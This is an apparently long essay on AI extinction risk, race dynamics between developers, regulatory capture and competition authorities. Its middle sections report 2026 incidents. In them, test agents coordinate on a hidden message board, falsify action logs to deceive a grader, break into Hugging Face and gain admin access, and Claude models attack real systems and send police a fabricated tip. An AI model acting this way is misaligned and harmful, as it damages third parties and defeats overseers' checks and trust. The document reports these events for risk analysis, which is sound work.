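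Estimates of the chance of extinction are meaningful, because someone who says 10 percent disagrees with someone who says 0.1 percent, and the two ought to act differently. But time will not easily show which of them is right. Extinction would leave no one to compare the forecasts, and survival would be only weak evidence. Suppose one forecaster gives a 10 percent chance of extinction within a decade and another gives 1 percent. If humanity has survived to 2036, the first will have given that outcome a 90 percent chance and the second 99 percent, so survival would favour the second forecaster by a ratio of only 1.1 to 1.

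Predictions about the steps along the way are easier to check. Newport, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, recalls a former OpenAI engineer who was certain in 2023, wrongly, that the company was months away from runaway self-improvement. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes an attempt to learn which developments would shift the views of people worried about AI and of sceptics. The worried group would learn most from progress in alignment research, or the lack of it. The creation of lethal technologies and a demonstration of an AI system seeking power in a harmful way were among the things most likely to change the sceptics' minds.

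## What the 2026 incidents show about losing control of AI systems

The closest thing so far to the demonstration that would sway those sceptics came in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets for other developers. The agents took passwords and control of computers without permission. But they did it to pass a test, so neither side can easily use the incident as evidence.

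Two detailed accounts came out on 26 August. OpenAI published *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), and Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group. The three spent six days at OpenAI's offices.

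### The attack on Hugging Face

The test, ExploitGym, measures whether a model can break into software. Each agent gets a target program, a known weakness to exploit, and a hidden piece of data (the "flag") to retrieve as proof. OpenAI wanted to see what the models could do, so it had switched off the safeguards against hacking that its public products have. It intended the agents to work alone and without internet access.

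Many of the agents had an impossible task. The test's creators estimate that 30 to 40 percent of the targets cannot be broken in the intended way, and OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models. On 8 July an agent stuck on one of these unsolved tasks left a request for help on an internal service that other agents could read, and they answered. Over the next five days about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there. About 95 percent of the agents in the attack ran an unreleased research model, and about 5 percent ran GPT-5.6 Sol, which is available to the public.

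Within hours the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task without breaking into its target. But they had read the research paper behind the test and believed the grader would inspect the record of each agent's actions and fail those that had cheated, so hundreds of them tried to deceive it. Some built easier copies of their targets and tried, unsuccessfully, to swap them in. Others learned to falsify their records to show one command while they ran another. Wijk and colleagues found falsified entries in about 7 percent of the roughly 1,300 records they examined, all of them small trials.

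The agents went to Hugging Face looking for clues about the grader, and about 700 of them joined the attack. They ran commands on 41 parts of the company's production system and downloaded four private code repositories, according to OpenAI's technical report. The damage was small. Hugging Face found no tampering with the software it distributes and no bulk copying of databases, although Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* points out that these findings cover only the machines and logs the company examined.

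None of this could have raised the agents' scores, because OpenAI's version of the grader checked only for the correct flag, which most of the agents already had.

Hugging Face shut the agents out on 13 July and announced a break-in on 16 July. OpenAI did not discover what its agents were doing until 19 July, when an alarm flagged odd activity on its own network. By then, the agents had gained administrator control of a research cluster there. OpenAI linked them to the Hugging Face break-in the next day.

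OpenAI had missed several earlier chances to intervene. In late May an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet. On 27 June an alert led staff to the same kind of behaviour in an ExploitGym run, but they advised that the run did not need to stop. A week later the agents' traffic took the internal service offline. OpenAI rebuilt it, which incidentally erased the messages. Testing resumed on 7 July, and the agents had a new message board the next day.

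### What OpenAI paused

OpenAI stopped the ExploitGym runs and locked away the research model. On 18 August it announced that it had also paused trial-and-error training on its latest models intended for release. The two-week pause was the first time OpenAI had halted any development over safety, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). The largest planned training run was still on hold on 26 August.

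The break-in was only part of the reason. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) also cites early evidence that Astra, its next model, might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability defined in the company's safety policy. OpenAI had already promised to pause at that level, and it told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", so it's hard to say how much it would have stopped because of the Hugging Face break-in alone.

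### Where OpenAI and METR differ

The two accounts agree on most of the events but not on why the agents attacked. OpenAI calls the agents' attempts to look up solutions online "a primary driver". Wijk and colleagues think the agents were mostly trying to find out how the grader worked. They had an AI system classify 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. It classified about 60 percent as mainly targeting the grader and roughly 30 percent as mainly seeking solutions or other agents' work. The categories overlap, and OpenAI itself writes that thoughts about the grader kept many agents attacking Hugging Face.

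An agent that studies how to fool the grader is doing something more serious than looking up answers, which is ordinary cheating, because it targets the check people rely on to detect cheating.

OpenAI's summary gives no number of agents and does not mention the falsified records, but it quotes several agents that refused to take part, including one that called the attack "clearly unethical". Wijk and colleagues found that such refusals were rare. Of 533 agents that were on the message board well before the attack began, more than 90 percent joined in. Between three and six agents in the whole collection considered alerting a human, and none did.

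OpenAI set the period that METR's investigation covered, which ended on 13 July and so left out most of the intrusion into OpenAI's network. The investigators could not run the research model themselves. They also had too much material to read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation, to analyse it. Sol made errors that took them some time to catch, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. METR's broad findings rest on many quoted messages and are probably right, but the percentages are less certain than they look.

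### The incidents at Anthropic, Meta and Google

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that three Claude models had broken into the systems of real organisations during hacking exercises. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding with an outside testing company had left the connection open. Anthropic judged this to be closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure.

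In August, Anthropic was still confident that its guardrails prevented the sort of misbehaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

On 9 September Anthropic withdrew its first diagnosis. It had found a fourth case, and it now blamed two faults in the models as well as the open connection. One was "biased reasoning", meaning that Claude explained away evidence that its surroundings were real. The other was "recklessness", a willingness to do harm to finish a task.

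In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public library that programmers install code from. Fifteen real systems ran it, and Claude used passwords from one of them to enter a security company's database. Claude repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that it was in a simulation. To test that belief, Anthropic's researchers replayed the episode from various points with stronger hints that the internet was real. Claude conceded that real harm was more likely but usually attacked anyway. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

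Another model had looked better in July because it stopped after identifying its target as real. When researchers reran that episode, the model usually kept attacking. Claude Opus 4.7 identified the company it was attacking as real but treated it as part of the exercise.

Anthropic found no coordination between agents, no attempt to hide and no goal beyond the assigned exercise. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 case, newer models took severely harmful actions about 30 percent of the time, compared with about 80 percent for Mythos 5. That is an improvement, but 30 percent is still not reassuring. One of Anthropic's monitoring systems would also have missed the original incident, because Claude's reasoning led the monitor to treat the incident as having no real stakes.

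On 9 October, Anthropic disclosed a further batch of milder cases. Claude had worked around restrictions on outside websites, including some run by US government agencies, and Claude Haiku 4.5 had sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* reports that Anthropic attributed most of this to Claude persisting when it could not finish a task as given. Anthropic thought Claude had made up the tip as sample text, not to deceive anyone. The company described the real-world impact as minimal but cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations. The Trump administration responded by requiring AI companies to notify the victims of such incidents, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites and fake police tip*.

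Meta disclosed in August that a model it was developing had hacked an outside system after an independent tester left internet access open, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), from the office of Rep. Ted Lieu. Google confirmed in September that its Gemini model had entered real companies' systems during tests, The Indian Express reported. Similar failures at four companies are harder to attribute to the quirks of one model, though all four companies were running much the same kind of test.

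### Which steps towards extinction the incidents support

The incidents bear most directly on the claim that training can give a system aims its developers did not intend. OpenAI reviewed a training run that had contributed to the research model and found that agents increasingly probed forbidden parts of their environment during the run. The training reinforced this behaviour, and unauthorised messages between agents also became more common. This is better evidence than the older experiments in which agents handled buckets and keys, because these models were among the most capable in existence and nobody was trying to produce the fault.

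The incidents also give some support to Bostrom's point that power is useful for almost any goal. Of the 100 agents whose motives Wijk and colleagues had classified, 66 showed a general interest in gaining passwords or shared computing systems. Thorstad had replied that an agent's other values might still hold it back, and some of these agents did voice scruples. One vetoed a plan to email the owner of a dataset because that would be manipulative, even though agents on the same message board were breaking into the company that hosted the data. Another noted that the attack was outside its task but reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." These scruples affected details of what the agents did but seldom stopped an agent from taking part.

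The coordination between agents was probably the biggest surprise. Agents with different tasks divided up the work, passed on notes when their time was running out and took orders from one another. Some deliberately risked failing their own tests to gather information for the rest. One agent paused because it thought it should not harm real systems, then resumed when another posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. This fits Amodei's doubt that well-behaved AI systems would restrain a rogue one, since most of these systems shared a model and misbehaved together.

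The evidence for lasting power-seeking is much weaker. The agents were working toward a passing grade, and several ruined their own runs to help the others, which would not be expected of systems focused on survival. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents falsified records to fool the automated grader, but showed only rare and weak signs of trying to hide from people. The attack faded when a large share of the agents stopped running early on 12 July, for reasons the investigators could not establish. When Hugging Face cancelled the stolen passwords the next day, one agent misread the resulting error as a sign that the server was busy and waited.

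The agents also did not show that they could resist correction, mostly because hardly anyone tried to correct them. Hugging Face tried and succeeded. OpenAI's clean-up in early July is more troubling. OpenAI removed the agents' access and wiped their messages, but new agents rebuilt the message board almost at once. The new agents were not defending anything. The research model had been in training while the first board existed, and OpenAI thinks its habit of communicating this way began then. Stopping every agent would not have removed that habit, but locking away the model did.

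Carlsmith's later premises require more than a trillion dollars of damage and then the permanent disempowerment of nearly everyone. Nothing in 2026 came close to either. Anyone who thought alignment would be easy has good reason to reconsider after these incidents. The superforecasters already expected it to be hard. They were optimistic because they expected people to contain the damage, which is roughly what happened in July, though late.

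### Careless engineering

Many security specialists explain the incidents more simply. Ross McKerchar of the security company Sophos had already described the OpenAI case as more about containment than about an attacker, and he argued that the same lesson applied to Anthropic's disclosure. In *When AI doesn’t know the target is real*, he maintains that the security practices of the past three decades still decide the outcome. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* likewise concludes that the cause of Anthropic's cases "was not a model deciding to break out".

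OpenAI gave its agents shared passwords, left its best monitoring off during these tests and let a run continue after staff had traced an alert to it. The company calculates that its current monitoring would have caught the agents more than a day before they breached Hugging Face. In a later experiment, adding the instructions and software that surround its public products cut the models' tendency to attack infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. Anthropic believes none of its four cases would have happened if the tests had been sealed off as intended.

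But poor containment explains only how the agents got out, not why they then attacked someone. OpenAI had tested its barriers, and the agents got past them by finding flaws that nobody knew about. In another case, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access for a test, and the model took a series of unauthorised actions, as Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges.

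This reading is reassuring about today's models because engineers can fix careless containment, but it is less reassuring about later ones. The extinction argument does not depend on developers being careful, and in this case a leading developer took nearly two months to understand what the warning signs meant. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that, in a separate test, a model from the same family as Astra found a digital key that earlier agents had left behind and used it to gain administrator access.

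### Amodei's forecast

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, his September essay calling for a slowdown, Amodei (2026) treats the break-in as a warning to every frontier developer. He accepts that nobody was hurt and that the economic damage was minimal. But he fears that 6 to 12 months from then, an equally misaligned but more capable swarm of agents might be able to seize "the entire internet with a persistent botnet" (a network of hijacked computers under common control) and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He expects the possible damage to keep growing after that if AI becomes more powerful without the necessary guardrails.

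Amodei is forecasting what a swarm could do between about March and September 2027, and he gives no probability. A year without such damage would not prove him wrong, particularly if companies tighten their security in the meantime. Even if he is right, damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars would fall short of Carlsmith's trillion-dollar mark, and ruining the internet would be far less severe than extinction. The harm to people could still be severe, because hospitals and power companies depend on the internet.

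He bases the 6 to 12 months on how quickly capabilities are growing now that AI helps build its successors. That growth supports the idea of a stronger swarm, but defenders will have stronger models too. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he had expressed some hope that defenders could keep up.

Much depends on whether the swarm would be "persistent". In July the agents ran on OpenAI's computers, and the company could end their runs once it knew about them. A swarm could use hijacked home computers to attack other targets, but most home computers lack the specialised chips needed to run a frontier model. The developer could still switch off the system directing the attack if it noticed in time, unless the swarm had also copied its model to a data centre outside the developer's control.

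## Why competition between developers is part of the argument

OpenAI's two-week pause in August 2026 showed that a frontier developer can slow down on its own. According to the race argument, such pauses will be short even if every developer wants the industry to slow down, because one that stops alone loses customers and researchers to its rivals, and somebody else builds the dangerous system anyway.

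Anthropic has acted on this reasoning. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the first version of the company's safety policy committed it to pause if its models were about to reach a new capability level before adequate protections were ready. In February 2026 the company dropped that pledge. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in "unilateral commitments" if "competitors are blazing ahead". Yet in November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment, in a post reproduced in Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026). Competition evidently pushes companies to hurry but does not force them to, and a company in the lead can delay more easily than one in third place.

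### Two models of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) formalized the argument before either company existed. It models several teams competing to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a level of skill and chooses how much care to take. Care slows a team down, so its score is its skill minus its care, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's level of care is the probability that its AI works safely. If the AI does not work safely, everyone suffers a disaster.

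A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. The value it places on a rival's success depends on what the paper calls enmity, falling from 1 with no enmity to 0, the same as a disaster, with full enmity.

The teams reach a Nash equilibrium, in which no team would gain by changing only its own level of care. The model has *n* teams with enmity *e* (from 0 to 1), and *μ* measures how much skill matters compared with cutting corners. If no team knows its own skill or any other team's, the chance of disaster is 1 − *μ*/(*en*), or zero if *μ* is at least *en*. When *μ* and *e* are both 1, the risk is 50 percent with two teams and 80 percent with five. Halving the enmity between the two teams would reduce their risk to zero.

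If each of two hostile teams learns how skilled it is, the risk rises from 50 to 67 percent, and it stays at 67 percent if they also learn each other's skill. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to gamble, and a leader that sees a rival close behind has to cut corners to stay ahead.

These percentages shouldn't be applied to real companies. The model's contest has a definite finish line, and the model doesn't allow for a disaster worse than a hated rival's victory, though most people would regard extinction as worse. The direction of the effects does carry over. In the model, more hostility always increases the danger, and more teams usually do too. Armstrong and colleagues therefore thought the most useful way to reduce the number of teams would be to encourage them to merge. A competition authority would normally see a merger between leading rivals as a problem.

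In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, applied the idea to businesses. They assumed that being first brings at least a moderate advantage and that companies care only about profit. They didn't believe the second assumption but wanted a pessimistic case. They also conceded that being first might bring no advantage, since latecomers can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes.

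On these assumptions, companies face a collective action problem. They would all do better if they all took care, but each expects to gain by taking less care. A price war has the same structure, but competition law protects it because customers benefit. Cutting corners on safety is different because much of the harm falls on outsiders.

Drug companies also profit from being first, but Askell and colleagues argued that they don't race to the bottom because regulators, courts and customers make selling an unsafe drug expensive. They thought AI companies faced much weaker versions of these pressures. They concluded that companies are more likely to cooperate if they trust one another, gain a lot from shared restraint and expect a general race to hurt them all. Cooperation is also more likely if cheating brings little reward and does little damage to the company that kept its word.

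### A worked example

In this example with invented figures, two companies share a market worth 100. They get 50 each if both pace or both race, but if only one races, it gets 90 and its rival gets 10. A catastrophe would wipe out these earnings and cost each company 500. The probability of a catastrophe is 2 percent if both pace, 6 percent if one races and 12 percent if both race.

When both pace, each has a 98 percent chance of earning 50 and a 2 percent chance of losing 500, which averages 49 − 10 = 39. The same sum gives the other results:

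| One company's average result | Its rival paces | Its rival races |
|---|---|---|
| It paces | 39 | −20.6 |
| It races | 54.6 | −16 |

If its rival paces, a company earns 54.6 by racing and 39 by pacing. If its rival races, the company loses 16 by racing and 20.6 by pacing. Racing is the better choice either way, so both companies race and lose 16 each, when they could have earned 39 each by pacing. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and companies can end up in it without being greedy or stupid.

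Now suppose that a catastrophe would cost each company 1,000. If both pace, each gains 29. If only one races, it gains 24.6 and its rival loses 50.6. If both race, each loses 76. Pacing is now the better choice whatever the rival does, although the market and the probabilities haven't changed. A company that races may therefore do so because it doubts the danger, not because its rivals leave it no option.

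Disagreement about the danger can be enough to keep two companies from both pacing their development. If one puts the loss from a catastrophe at 1,000 and the other at 500, the first will pace and the second will race. The first company then loses most of the market and, by its own estimate, faces three times the risk it would face if both paced.

This example also includes only the company's own losses. Extinction would kill billions of people, but a company cannot lose more than everything it owns, and Askell and colleagues note that this limit can lead it to give too little weight to the worst outcomes. Its executives would die too, which should restrain those who believe extinction could happen.

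### Four types of race

In the 2013 model, a catastrophe could be no worse than the victory of a completely hated rival. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) removed that restriction. Most of them work at the Belgian university KU Leuven, and two are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that has called for a ban on superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe. Their preprint concerns two states rather than companies. Each state can race or pause. If a state races and wins, there is a 15 percent chance of catastrophe. If it pauses, it removes the risk from its own system.

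The states' choices depend on how far apart they are, how much the winner gains over the loser, how certain the technology is and how much a loss of control would cost. Roussel and colleagues find four types of race:

| Type | Outcome | When it arises |
|---|---|---|
| Safe Harmony | Both pause | Each fears catastrophe so much that it would pause even if the other raced |
| Trust | Both pause, or both race | Each prefers to pause, but only if the other does |
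| Subversion | The leader pauses and the laggard races | The laggard sees a chance to overtake and fears catastrophe too little to stop |
| Preemption | Both race | Each fears the other's victory more than catastrophe |

Under the preprint's formulas, if two evenly matched states compete for a winner-take-all prize and there is little doubt that superintelligence is possible, Preemption gives way to Trust once losing control is about 1.6 times as bad as a safe victory is good. Safe Harmony requires losing control to be nearly 9 times as bad. If the winner's advantage shrinks by 30 percent, the threshold for Trust falls by half, to about 0.8.

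The two invented companies can also face a Trust problem, if the cost stays at 1,000 but the risk when both race is 8 percent instead of 12. Each company still does best to pace if its rival paces, gaining 29 rather than 24.6, but if its rival races, it loses 34 by racing too and 50.6 by pacing. Pacing therefore makes sense only if a company is at least about 79 percent sure that its rival will pace. In this case, a reliable way for the companies to check on each other could change the outcome even if neither became more worried about AI.

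The preprint shows that a pause can be in a state's own interest, but not that the United States or China is near the point where it would be. The 15 percent figure is a loose reading of surveys in which between 38 and 51 percent of researchers saw at least a 10 percent chance of extremely bad outcomes. The model also assumes a single decision by two players. There are more than two frontier developers, and the model's creators expect that adding players would leave less room for a pause.

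### How competition can reward safety

In all these models, a developer that takes care loses its lead. David Sacks, who chairs President Trump's council of science and technology advisers, thinks the market already gives developers a commercial reason to be careful. Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026) reprints his answer to Amodei's September essay. Sacks wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI have a duopoly at the frontier and can slow down without anyone's permission. He argued that slowing down would also be good business, because customers avoid models that take unauthorised actions, and a company whose product enabled a serious cyberattack would face huge liability claims.

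In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes a "Race to the Top" in which careful companies set standards that others have to match. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that those companies almost always take more interest in the practice afterward. He is hardly a neutral witness, but good researchers are scarce, so their preferences plausibly influence companies. He also admits that this approach works best for the company in the lead and that staying in the lead speeds up the whole field, so the same belief that makes a developer careful can give it a reason to race.

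The Hugging Face break-in exposes a gap in Sacks's argument. Aditya Sinha pointed out in The New Indian Express that OpenAI's agents had attacked third parties, whose losses don't affect which model customers choose. Courts can make OpenAI pay for such harm, but only afterwards and only up to what the company has, and there would be no courts after human extinction.

Competition also fails to reward safety that buyers cannot see. Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* gives the example of the Boeing 737 Max. Boeing was trying to catch up with Airbus and hid the aircraft's limitations, and people died as a result. Airlines care a great deal about crashes, but they could not take into account a flaw they did not know about. Customers of AI companies are in a similar position, because even the developers cannot fully explain how their models reach decisions.

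### The danger of having only a few developers

The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that having fewer rival developers would make matters worse, even if rivalry makes AI dangerous. It contends that Amodei's plan would give existing companies a virtual monopoly over something they themselves consider immensely dangerous. These companies would become "too big to fail" as government departments and the armed forces came to rely on them, so a regulator could hardly threaten to close one whose models were misbehaving.

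Anthropic's history supports this objection. Amodei left OpenAI to found a company that would put more emphasis on safety. If the law had required expensive approval before anyone could train a large model, he might have had to stay at OpenAI and raise his concerns there. Rivals also learn from one another's failures. When OpenAI disclosed one, the disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own test records.

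Defenders may need a choice of models as well. Hugging Face could not use Claude to analyse the July attack because Anthropic's safeguards restrict questions about hacking. According to The American Conservative, Hugging Face instead used GLM, a Chinese model that anyone can download and run. GLM helped the victim in this case, but attackers can download it too.

The race models largely leave out this danger. Armstrong and colleagues count any safe victory as a success for the winner and represent what the winner might do to everyone else only as enmity. Someone who fears a permanent dictatorship more than an accident could accept their mathematics and still want more teams in the race.

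Unrestrained racing may also reduce competition. Askell and colleagues cite research finding that races without a finish line tend to end with one company dominant. They also stress that companies can cooperate on safety while competing on everything else, so pacing development need not reduce the number of developers. Whether it does depends on the rules, particularly on whether they make it harder for new companies to enter.

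### Stigler and regulatory capture

The suspicion that safety rules protect established companies draws on the work of George Stigler, an economist at the University of Chicago. Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and serves mainly its interests. Carrigan and Coglianese note in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that he never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in the article, though people now associate it with him.

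Stigler asked why an industry with political power would want regulation rather than just money. He answered that a subsidy would attract newcomers who would share it, while control over entry keeps them out. The US Civil Aeronautics Board had not approved any new trunk airlines since its creation in 1938. Would-be truckers filed more than 5,000 applications a year for new licences, yet the number of licensed carriers kept falling while the freight they hauled grew immensely.

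Voters put up with this because each of them loses only a little. ProMarket (2021) describes a contest between well-organised producers and consumers who are neither organised nor informed.

A later ProMarket article lists overclaiming as the first of the theory's weaknesses. Stigler acknowledged that some regulation really is a burden, such as heavy taxes on whiskey. He also found that politics can favour small companies, which those who cite him against Anthropic tend to leave out. Under the oil import quotas of 1959, the smallest refineries received quotas equal to 11.4 percent of the oil they processed, while the largest received 3.8 percent.

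Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) describes the economist Sam Peltzman's milder version, in which rules that do some good can still favour big companies. Drug trials protect patients, but a large manufacturer can afford them far more easily than a small innovator. After the 2008 financial crisis, American rules meant to make banks safer led many smaller banks to leave the business. This version fits AI best because it recognises that the danger can be real and the rules can still help Anthropic.

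There are good reasons to apply the theory here. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) says capture is more likely where technology changes fast, companies know more than their regulators, and a few companies hold most of the resources. All three conditions are true of frontier AI. Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) adds that audits are a fixed cost that a large company can easily absorb and a startup cannot. A slowdown would also let companies with enormous training bills spend less without fear of being overtaken.

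The choice of inspectors is another weak point. Amodei wants outside evaluators such as METR to work inside every frontier developer. The American Conservative reports that METR has received funding from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Amodei's sister. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, believes that Amodei is sincere and that commercial racing is dangerous, but he thinks evaluators who sit beside Anthropic's engineers on a fifth of their pay will eventually apply for jobs there. Amodei cites bank examiners as a precedent, but they work inside banks because the government requires it.

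The evidence on the other side is also substantial. Armstrong and colleagues published the race argument two years before OpenAI existed, so nobody invented it to protect the company's market share. Stigler's theory also works best when producers want the same thing, and the industry is badly divided. According to Sinha, the heads of Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI telephoned Trump in August to stop a proposed self-regulatory body, arguing that it would entrench the top three laboratories.

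Sinha also questions the regulatory capture explanation because the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic in March, and a company does not usually capture a regulator that is punishing it. This is weaker evidence, since a company can fall out with one part of a government while seeking favor with another. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which opposes a central AI regulator, nonetheless observes that in recent decades technology companies have rarely lobbied for barriers against competitors and have more often exploited existing rules.

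In October 2025, well before the 2026 essay, Sacks accused Anthropic of "fear-mongering" to capture regulators after the company backed a Californian transparency law. Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, replied that simple rules with thresholds would protect startups, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. He is right about small companies, but a company would lose its exemption on reaching the frontier, just as it starts to threaten the leaders.

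Regulatory capture is therefore a good reason to ask who pays the auditors, who is exempt and whether injured people can still sue. Neither capture nor the officials' charge of "moat-digging" has any bearing on how likely a catastrophe is.

### China

An agreement among American companies would not bind anyone in China. "If we just pause all development, they will race ahead," Sacks told CBS News, according to Asianet Newsable's *Former Trump Adviser Tells Anthropic CEO To 'Step Aside'*. Amodei shares this worry and opposes a full pause partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". He also wants the United States to keep restricting exports of advanced chips. On this view, American companies can slow down by themselves only as much as the American lead allows.

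ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that limit. Chinese models have trailed American ones by about seven months, judging by public release dates, and the article adds two months because American companies wait longer to release their best models. The leading American developers also have roughly 16 times as much computing power. That alone should put them about 13 months ahead, but Chinese developers make up perhaps half of this lead through distillation, which means training their models on the outputs of American ones.

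If American companies slowed down, Chinese ones would have less to copy. ChinaTalk concludes that limits on computing power or automated research would shrink the American lead but probably not eliminate it. Waiting longer to release finished models might not narrow the true gap at all.

This is reassuring if a slowdown lasts only a few months. But in his September essay, Amodei hoped to gain "an extra year or two" for safety research. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese developers would be only 13 or 14 months behind even if they could not follow American work at all. A one-year delay would then use up nearly the whole lead, and a two-year delay would lose it unless China slowed down too. The estimates rest on scarce evidence about distillation, so the real lead could be several months longer or shorter.

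How far developers can slow down also depends on what losing the lead would mean. Trump believes that "whoever wins AI wins", which in the Leuven model sets the winner's advantage at its maximum and leaves the least room for a pause. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) quotes a warning by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that officials who think this way might accept a double-digit risk of losing control to avoid falling behind, much as the slogan "Better dead than Red" treated nuclear war as preferable to defeat. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States cannot just stop while China continues, but asks how a small advantage in AI models would turn into military domination when factories, energy and alliances also count. Nobody has given a convincing answer. If a lead of a few months is not decisive, American companies could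 slow down more.

Sinha reads Amodei's plan as an example of Subversion, in which the leader pauses, the laggard races and export controls keep the laggard from catching up. He objects that chip controls do not make China more afraid of catastrophe. The Leuven formulas support his objection, and they also imply that a state further behind must fear catastrophe more before it will pause. But a distant laggard is also unlikely to win, so a leader with a long enough lead could pause fairly safely whatever China did. It is not clear from ChinaTalk's figures that the American lead is that long.

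The first Chinese reactions were hostile. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the Global Times, a state newspaper, called the proposal an attempt to preserve Washington's "monopolistic hegemony". The White House has since taken steps to establish a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. An agreement on the speed of AI development would be much harder to check than the Cold War treaties that limited missiles. Satellites could count missiles, but a data centre training a new model looks the same from the outside as one answering customers' questions.

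## How British and American competition authorities first answered, from 2023

Competition officials in Britain and the United States began studying advanced AI in the spring of 2023, more than three years before Amodei asked for an antitrust waiver. Nobody had yet asked them to approve a slowdown, so they had to decide how much of the danger was their responsibility. Britain's CMA decided early, and in writing, that most of it was outside its remit.

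### A request that included safety

In March 2023 the British government published a White Paper, a formal statement of planned policy, on regulating AI. The government wanted to rely on existing laws and regulators, at least at first. It asked those regulators, including the CMA, to apply five principles in their own fields. The first was "safety, security and robustness". The others covered transparency, fairness, accountability and people's ability to challenge harmful outcomes.

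Ministers had asked a competition authority to think about safety, but the principles had no legal force. In *The Competition and Markets Authority’s response to government’s White Paper, ‘AI regulation’*, published that June, the CMA pointed out that regulators could not enforce the principles directly and would have to rely on any existing duties that overlapped with them.

The CMA's work overlapped only slightly with AI safety. It said that it prevents harms such as reduced innovation and higher costs, and that it considers safety only through "these narrow lenses". As an example, it cited two cases against Amazon and Google over fake product reviews, in which one issue was whether the companies' AI filters could withstand attempts to fool them.

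### What the CMA took on and what it left out

By then the CMA had opened its own inquiry. Its launch document, *AI Foundation Models* (4 May 2023), listed three subjects for study: competition between the companies that develop foundation models, including what keeps newcomers out; how the models might change competition in other markets, such as internet search and office software; and consumer protection, particularly against false or misleading output.

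The CMA also listed seven subjects that it would not focus on, because other authorities or the government were better placed to deal with them. The first was "the opportunities and risks of artificial general intelligence and wider issues of AI alignment". Artificial general intelligence usually means AI that can match people at most kinds of mental work. The CMA made an exception for alignment problems that affect consumers, so the review could cover a chatbot that misled a customer about a refund, but not a system that resisted being shut down.

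This document came out about six weeks after the letter calling for a pause and 26 days before the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction, so it was not a reply to that statement. Its list of exclusions also included a detailed assessment of advanced chips, but by April 2024 the CMA was examining competition in AI chips. It did not reconsider its exclusion of general intelligence and alignment in the same way.

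### The market the CMA found

The CMA published its first full report, *AI Foundation Models*, on 18 September 2023, after consulting more than 70 developers, business users, consumer groups, academics and others. The report described a range of ways the market might develop, without predicting which would happen. One question it left open was whether a developer needs cutting-edge performance to compete. The answer also matters to the race argument, because a company that can profit well from last year's capabilities has less reason to hurry.

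Seven months later the CMA was more worried. Its update paper of 11 April, *AI Foundation Models* (2024), reported that developers had released over 120 foundation models since the September report, bringing the known total to more than 330. Despite this growth, the CMA was concerned about a few very large companies that sold the computing power, held the data and owned the products through which most people would encounter AI.

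It identified three connected risks. Companies that control essential inputs, such as computing power, might withhold them from rivals. Companies that dominate a market might steer customers towards their own AI services, for example by building a model into an operating system or a search engine. And partnerships between leading companies might strengthen their existing power.

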